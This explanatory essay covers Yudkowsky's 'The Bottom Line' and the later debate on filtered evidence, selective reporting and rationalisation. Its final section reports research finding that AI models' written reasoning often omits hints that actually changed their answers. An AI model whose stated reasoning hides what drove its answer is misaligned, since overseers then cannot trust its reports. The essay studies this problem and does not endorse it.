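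Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that he held the misreading himself for a while. He took "The Bottom Line" to mean that a listener should work out what process produced the speaker's conclusion and ignore any other evidence the speaker offers. He made an exception for mathematical proofs. With anything weaker, he reminded himself how convincing cherry-picked evidence can seem, and he noticed that almost everyone cherry-picks when explaining their views. The rule also made him uneasy about defending his own beliefs unless he could describe how he had actually come to hold them.

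Demski now thinks he was throwing away data because selection had contaminated it, when he should have been modeling the selection. His new rule is to estimate how convincing a case to expect, given how selectively the arguer chooses evidence, and to update on how the actual case compares. A better case than expected should raise the listener's confidence, and a worse one should lower it even if it looks favorable on its own, as with the three heads when the speaker has named every head he had.

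On this view, a proof differs from ordinary evidence only in degree. Bob won't find a valid proof of a false theorem however long he searches, but someone who searches long enough through true facts will usually find a few that favor a false claim. The strength of a case depends on how often a search like the arguer's would turn up one this good if the claim were false. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* asked whether any forms of argument are safe from sabotage by a clever arguer, and suggested machine-checkable proofs, though these take a great deal of work even in mathematics. The commenter thought something similar was probably possible in science, at least in theory, but onlookers would also need to be able to verify the experiments.

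*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) considers what everyday arguments are worth, given that they fall well short of proof. Making a convincing case is hard, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. A convincing case is therefore usually more probable if the claim is true. Suppose an arguer can convince a certain listener of 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a convincing case should move that listener from 50% to 60%. If the arguer could still convince the listener of 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, the ratio would be 9, and a convincing case should move the listener from 50% to 90%. So the evidence need not be weak if the listener is hard to fool. dkl9 describes people who often find false claims convincing as "convinced by the wrong things". The essay ends by asking readers to suppose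 that its conclusion was chosen in advance, and whether they are convinced anyway.

The essay is offered as a correction to "The Bottom Line", but the two are compatible. In the parable, the likelihood ratio of 1 applies to the arguer's written conclusion, considered by itself. The essay is about his argument for that conclusion, which can give a listener new information about the boxes.

### What silence means

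In the examples with Bob and the coin, the listener learns from what the speaker leaves out. This is easy to get wrong. It is tempting to think that if someone's "yes" is to count for anything, they must have been able to answer "no". Demski argues that they need only have been able to stay silent. When he stops to check carefully whether he is dreaming, he concludes that he is awake, and he trusts the result, although he almost never manages to perform the check in a dream and so almost never gets the answer "dreaming". The balance in conservation of expected evidence is between hearing something and not hearing it:

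P(H) = P(hear E)P(H|hear E) + P(not hear E)P(H|not hear E).

The second term covers every way of not hearing E, including the possibility that the speaker never thought of it. How far the listener's confidence should fall depends on how likely the speaker was to speak up if H were true. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* describes a formidable opponent who keeps sending links in support of a political movement, and considers what to conclude if the links stopped. The opponent might have run out of evidence or given up on the recipient. Since the first is a real possibility, the piece counts continued argument as at least weak evidence for the opponent's side.

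Demski warns against pushing this too far, because people sometimes believe things for good reasons that they can't put into words. A listener who treats every failure to give reasons as a sign of error will often update in the wrong direction. He thinks it can make sense for people who have a lot of trust in each other's thinking to take claims of such reasons seriously, but he doesn't think everyone who makes these claims deserves that.

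### When the listener does not know the rule

Real speakers seldom say how they choose what to report, so a listener can assign probabilities to several possible rules. If a listener thinks the three rules for reporting the coin flips are equally likely, and that a speaker who picks flips in advance picks them at random, they should be 57% sure that the coin favors heads.

Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) raises a mathematical difficulty for this approach, involving logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. To use Bayes' theorem, the listener needs the probability that the speaker would say X under each hypothesis about her, and some hypotheses are easy to state but impossible to work through. Suppose the speaker, Carol, might be reading out theorems of arithmetic as a computer program finds them. Even if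 the program is short and the listener knows every line of it, no algorithm can determine for every statement whether Carol will ever announce it, because that depends on whether the statement has a proof. In the worst case, a listener can't fully work out what one of her remarks implies without knowing everything she will say later.

The problem is that the listener can't do all the computing that the method requires, even though Carol is honest and the listener may have the correct account of her among their hypotheses. The coin example, with 1,024 possible sequences and three rules, is small enough to avoid this problem. But no real reasoner can always meet the standard of "update on the fact that this speaker said this."

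A second advocate can save the listener much of this work. Yudkowsky says the theory behind most legal systems is that a case has two sides, and that between them someone has a motive to present every piece of evidence. If one advocate names all the heads and the other names all the tails, the listener has all ten flips and no longer needs to know why either advocate spoke. In the dilemma of the boxes, Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer. He doubts that this extends to questions with many sides and answers that are hard to see, because two parties shouting at each other may never find the right answer.

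The courtroom also relies on the advocates' statements being true, which the parable takes for granted. Demski had said that he lacked a practical example of Bayesian reasoning failing on filtered evidence, and *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from 2023, offers one. In its example, news sources fall into two camps, each trying to win over a listener who does not know how reliable any of the sources are. A listener persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. Two listeners with slightly different initial leanings can therefore read the same reports and form different but consistent pictures of who is honest. Hearing the other side doesn't settle the matter, because each camp's reports are also grounds for distrusting the other's.

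"Impossibility" still seems too strong. The listener could keep both pictures in mind, give each a probability, and look for a report they can check directly. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* similarly recommended gathering information from partisans of conflicting ideas and confirming what you can yourself or through people you trust.

### The Fully General Counterargument

A listener who has learned to ask how a speaker chose the evidence can also use that question as an excuse to ignore anyone. LessWrong's *Fully General Counterargument* defines the term as an argument that can be used to discount any conclusion a person dislikes, and gives the example of accusing an opponent of a cognitive bias. A listener can use the complaint that a speaker selected the evidence in the same way, since nearly everyone who explains a view selects evidence for it.

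*The Bottom Line* now closes with a warning against this. Yudkowsky writes that he means the post as a caution for the reader's own thinking, and that "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument if your aim is to keep your present beliefs. He adds that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. According to a commenter in the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky apparently added the warning a bit later, when he posted the follow-up. That would fit his reply to a reader of the original post, where he said his main point was about the evidence people should draw from their own conclusions, not a way to devalue someone else's arguments.

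*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives a reason for the warning. Yudkowsky says that if a contrary argument annoys you, you probably know the subject well enough to have taken a side, and you already know your side's best arguments. When your opponent leaves them out, that gives you no reason to suppose your side has other arguments you haven't heard. You have already counted the omitted evidence, so you should take what your opponent does tell you at face value.

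Suppose you have seen the seven coin flips that landed tails, and you are rightly 99.2% sure that the coin favors tails. An advocate for heads then tells you that the other three flips came up heads. You should drop to 94%. If you dismiss the three heads as filtered, you wrongly stay at 99.2%, and you have filtered the evidence yourself. Annoyance is not a reliable sign that someone has already seen the other side's evidence, since people also take sides on questions they have hardly studied.

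Yudkowsky gives the opposite advice to someone hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. That person should be wary, because they have not accounted for the evidence that was left out. He adds that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, after which they know it is solid. By Demski's rule, this works if the creationists argue well, because capable advocates with strong evidence would probably have used some of it in the five minutes. If they argue badly, the listener has learned much less about natural selection.

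## How the phrase is used and the norms that cite it

When people on LessWrong say that someone "wrote the bottom line first", they usually mean that the person settled on a conclusion and then looked for arguments to support it. They don't always use the phrase strictly. In June 2008 Yudkowsky described how the physicists Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski set out to disprove Enrico Fermi's suggestion that a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but found that a hydrogen bomb looked possible after all. He praised them because arguments had forced them away from the wrong conclusion on their bottom line. The 2012 commenter said that a conclusion still open to checking is not yet a bottom line, and by that stricter standard Teller and Konopinski had never written one.

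A LessWrong commenter in 2021 used the phrase in its stricter sense. The commenter often had a hunch from studying one field and looked for ways to explain it that would persuade readers from other fields. The commenter said this was not quite "writing the bottom line first", because the search sometimes exposed a problem with the belief and changed the commenter's mind.

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez asked Yudkowsky for key principles of better thinking. Yudkowsky answered that if he could convey only one concept, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalization. He then retold the story of the boxes, this time with a salesman working for the owner of box A, and added, "Your only chance to be rational is while you're still choosing sides." Taken literally, this would mean Teller and Konopinski deserve no credit for reasoning their way out of the position they started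 with.

*The Bottom Line* still has readers. In early 2026 it was listed first on LessWrong's tag page for rationalization, with 226 points from readers' votes, and the Effective Altruism Forum carries a Japanese translation. Dozens of posts and comments link to its companion, *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, on subjects including the Amanda Knox murder case, a ketogenic diet for cancer and a campaign to pause AI development. One link is in the announcement of a Sequences reading group on 12 May 2026, the 82nd meeting in a series at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. A link doesn't necessarily mean agreement, and one of the linking posts is titled *Against the Bottom Line*.

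### Giving your real reasons

Yudkowsky drew a practical rule from "The Bottom Line" in a follow-up of 6 November 2008, *Back Up and Ask Whether, Not Why*. If someone asks why you use a QWERTY keyboard and you can't remember ever having considered the question, asking yourself why will probably lead you to defend what you already do. Yudkowsky advises you to try to forget the answer, ask whether you should use one, and then report the considerations that decided it. The driver with the squealing brakes could use any of his excuses to explain why he hasn't had them fixed. He is more likely to go to a mechanic if he asks himself whether he should.

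A month later, in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to disagreements. Some people who rejected his views on superintelligent AI objected that he had no PhD. He suspected that they had immediately dismissed the views as strange or as science fiction, had thought of the PhD only when asked for a reason, and would have found another objection if he had one. So before answering an objection, it helps to ask whether the person would change their mind if it were resolved.

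This test can fail when someone has several good reasons. A buyer who turns down a house because it is damp, overpriced and far from work would still turn it down if it were dry. The damp is still a genuine reason, and the buyer would be right to mention it.

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth turned the same concern into a rule for writers. He noticed that people with an interesting idea often look for evidence about it, get lost in the research and never publish. He told them to stop trying to justify their beliefs and to describe what had actually led them to those beliefs. In his example, a person tests a box for signs of a cat, records the observations, and writes "there is a cat in this box" on the bottom line. The person might be right by luck, but readers who can see the process can copy its good parts and criticize its bad ones.

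Wentworth also argues that readers need to know how a writer reached a conclusion to judge how confident to be in it. He once looked up the peak populations of premodern empires and found that the big ones mostly reached about 60 to 80 million people. He then looked for anything remarkable that happened when the United States reached that size, and found the 1890 census, which was so large that officials had to automate the counting. He wondered whether the old empires had reached a limit on how much information they could process. He had little confidence in this theory because he thought of it after seeing the data. He would have found the coincidence impressive if he had predicted it.

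The difference can be large. Suppose there were 20 independent developments that Wentworth would have found suggestive, and each had a 5% chance of falling near the right date by accident. The chance that at least one did is 64%. If his theory guaranteed a match, finding one after an open-ended search would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A match with a single development named in advance would have a ratio of 20. A reader who sees only the finished argument can't tell which ratio applies.

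One commenter could not follow Wentworth's advice because they had never paid attention to where ideas came from. Another recalled a rule at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A manager there had sent back a draft on malaria and asked for footnotes citing what had actually led to each claim, instead of serious-looking sources found later. GiveWell's practice resembles the norm on LessWrong, but nothing in the story suggests that it came from Yudkowsky. Wentworth's box and bottom line are much closer to Yudkowsky's parable.

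### Reporting the other side's evidence

Someone can give their real reasons and still leave out everything that counts against those reasons. Zack M. Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), an explicit follow-up to *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, is mainly about listeners who trust a selective speaker. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 flips will produce about 100 tails. If listeners wrongly think a speaker is impartial, the speaker can report only those tails and persuade them that the coin nearly always lands tails.

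One biased speaker is fairly easy to detect, because her reports differ from everyone else's. Davis worries more about a community whose members all leave out the same things for fear of punishment. He imagines a society split between Blues and Greens, in which a third of facts seem to help the Blues, a third the Greens, and the rest are neutral gray. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones is suspected of being a secret Blue. Truth-seekers who report the facts as they find them will constantly exceed this limit.

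Davis then estimates the damage. Nine facts bear on some public decision, three of each color, and he measures the quality of the decision by the entropy of the discussion, a quantity that is highest when every fact gets equal attention:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that fact i receives. With equal attention to all nine facts, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.17. Green partisans suppress all three blue facts, which leaves log₂ 6, or about 2.58. People who merely stay within the limit do much better. Each can afford only one blue fact, but they need not all choose the same one, so all three come up, a third as often as the others. Each green or gray fact then gets 1/7 of the mentions and each blue fact 1/21, and H is about 3.03.

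The figures measure how evenly people discuss the facts, not how accurate their conclusions are, so the limit may be less harmless than they suggest. A commenter doubted for a similar reason that hiding three results of one color was equivalent to having six honest ones. People who hear about blue facts a third as often as green ones may conclude that the Greens have a much better case, even after hearing every fact. Davis asks readers to be skeptical of his assumptions and says it would be really bad if he had unconsciously chosen them to suit his conclusion.

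His partial remedy is for people to tell each other how they are filtering, if they can do so without being punished. He sums this up as "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A listener who knows that a speaker is limited to one blue fact for every three green ones will understand that a speaker who reaches that limit may have had more blue facts to report. One commenter tried this by announcing a general policy of avoiding national politics online unless a topic was personally important or relevant to effective altruism. But the commenter added that keeping such a statement up to date takes work, and that announcing a new taboo just as the subject becomes political may be especially risky.

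### Accusation and silence

Yudkowsky had seen people misuse this kind of idea before he wrote "The Bottom Line". In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (April 2007), he recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply the same skepticism to herself, and she replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

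In the same post, Yudkowsky describes telling an acquaintance that clever people can use their skill at arguing to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in his argument. People can also use "You wrote your bottom line first" to dismiss an argument without pointing to a flaw in it. Since nearly everyone selects arguments to fit a conclusion, the accusation is a good objection only if the accuser can show that this person would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

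Yudkowsky also cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to these biases because they had more knowledge to use against arguments they disliked. In response, he spent thirty minutes of his next talk on biases explaining how people defend what they already believe, and he resolved never to mention overconfidence to an audience without covering that first.

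Conscientious people can also take the norm too far when they apply it to themselves. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Demski quotes a writer, Grognor, who thought speaking in good faith meant giving the real reasons for a belief. Whenever Grognor was about to make up a reason, he would "clam up" and say he couldn't explain the claim. He would not cite a scientific paper he had learned of only after forming the belief.

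This spares the listener a false account of how Grognor came to his belief, but it may withhold the best evidence for it. Chemists would be poor teachers if they explained the structure of benzene only by describing Kekulé's dream. Demski now thinks people may offer other good reasons when they can't recall the original ones, and that a little cherry-picking is acceptable if they believe the conclusion and are not deliberately hiding anything. He calls this an uncomfortable position and wishes he could draw a sharper line. Davis's remedy would help, since a speaker can say "I don't remember why I first thought this, but I have since found this paper."

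Demski had a related habit of shutting down whenever he noticed an incentive that might make his words suspect. He now suggests mentioning the pressure, for example by admitting that one is worried about what the other person will think. Someone who is giving in to the pressure is unlikely to mention it, so mentioning it is some evidence of sincerity. He has low confidence in this advice, and it would stop working if insincere people learned to say the same thing.

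### Two reports on destroying the world

In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008), Yudkowsky compares two reports on whether physicists might accidentally destroy the world. LA-602 was a secret Manhattan Project report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who investigated Teller's suggestion that a hydrogen bomb might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They found that starting the reaction would take enormous energy and that the burning gas would radiate heat too fast to keep burning. But they wrote that there remained a "distinct possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way.

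The second report concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Walter Wagner had written to *Scientific American* suggesting that the collider might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was impossible, but he raised another danger, a "strangelet" that would convert ordinary matter into strange matter. Newspapers reported the story, and a committee investigated. The committee found no reason to delay the machine. Its report began with six pages for the general reader, followed by eighteen pages of physics.

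Robert Jaffe, the report's main author, later told a student that no scientist who understood the physics had thought the experiment posed the slightest threat, even before the committee met. He described the committee as an attempt to take people's fears seriously. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone had known what answer the report was supposed to give, and called it a work of public relations. He was not afraid of the collider, but reading the report had made him no more confident it was safe.

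Suppose a reader starts with a one-in-a-million chance that the collider is dangerous, and any review would approve a safe machine. If a review by curious investigators would miss a real danger 10% of the time, its approval should lower the reader's estimate to about one in ten million. If a review meant to reassure the public would miss the danger 95% of the time, its approval leaves the estimate almost where it was. (All these numbers are invented.)

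The physicists' opinion may still have been worth something. A commenter argued that they could dismiss the danger quickly because they already knew the relevant evidence from their work. In that case they had written their bottom line before the committee met, but by a good method, like an arguer who has X-rayed the boxes. The review would then add little to a verdict that already deserved considerable trust. Yudkowsky thought that any threat to human survival deserved longer consideration, however lopsided the question seemed.

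The physics in the report is also evidence, whatever the motives for writing it. Yudkowsky was convinced by the familiar argument that cosmic rays more energetic than anything in the collider have been striking natural targets for billions of years. A commenter discussing the newer Large Hadron Collider replied that the debris from cosmic rays flies off at great speed, whereas some of what a collider makes could be slow enough to stay and do damage. Other arguments, including the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe, but the cosmic-ray argument had the kind of weak step that Yudkowsky wanted reviewers to catch. He suggested that they write as though someone would shoot a hostage over any error, even one that left the conclusion unchanged.

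He thought a modern review could be honest only if it was classified, written for scientists and kept from the public for fifty years. One commenter suggested instead that LA-602 was candid because its writers expected the military to fund their project whatever they wrote, while the collider's defenders had no such assurance. Another pointed out that particle physicists who had spent years getting an accelerator built would still want it to run if their report were secret. The two reports differ in both secrecy and stakes, so comparing them can't show which explains the difference in candor. Independent review seems a better remedy, since a secret report can't help the public decide which risks to accept.

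Curiosity also does not guarantee a correct answer. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because of a reaction they had overlooked in lithium-7, one of its ingredients.

### Uses about AI

In 2022 the AI researcher Leo Gao applied the phrase to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. People are good at choosing a conclusion and then inventing a plausible argument for it, so a model that imitates human writing may do the same, even though it writes the explanation first. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured one form of the problem by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and an omitted hint doesn't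 prove that the rest of the reasoning was made up, but in most of these cases the reasoning left out something that helped determine the answer.

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (May 2026), which links to the post on motivated stopping, applies the same suspicion to people who study AI risk. Its author, who researched cognitive biases before moving to AI alignment, argues that bias has more influence when direct evidence is scarce, and that small biases compound over many stages of thought. For example, if each of four stages multiplies the odds of a welcome conclusion by 1.3, someone who should be 50% confident in it ends up 74% confident. In the comments, the author adds that strong disagreement among experts is a sign that you are probably overconfident, though people are often justified in their confidence on narrow questions. Such disagreement is a reason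 for both sides to lower their confidence, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.
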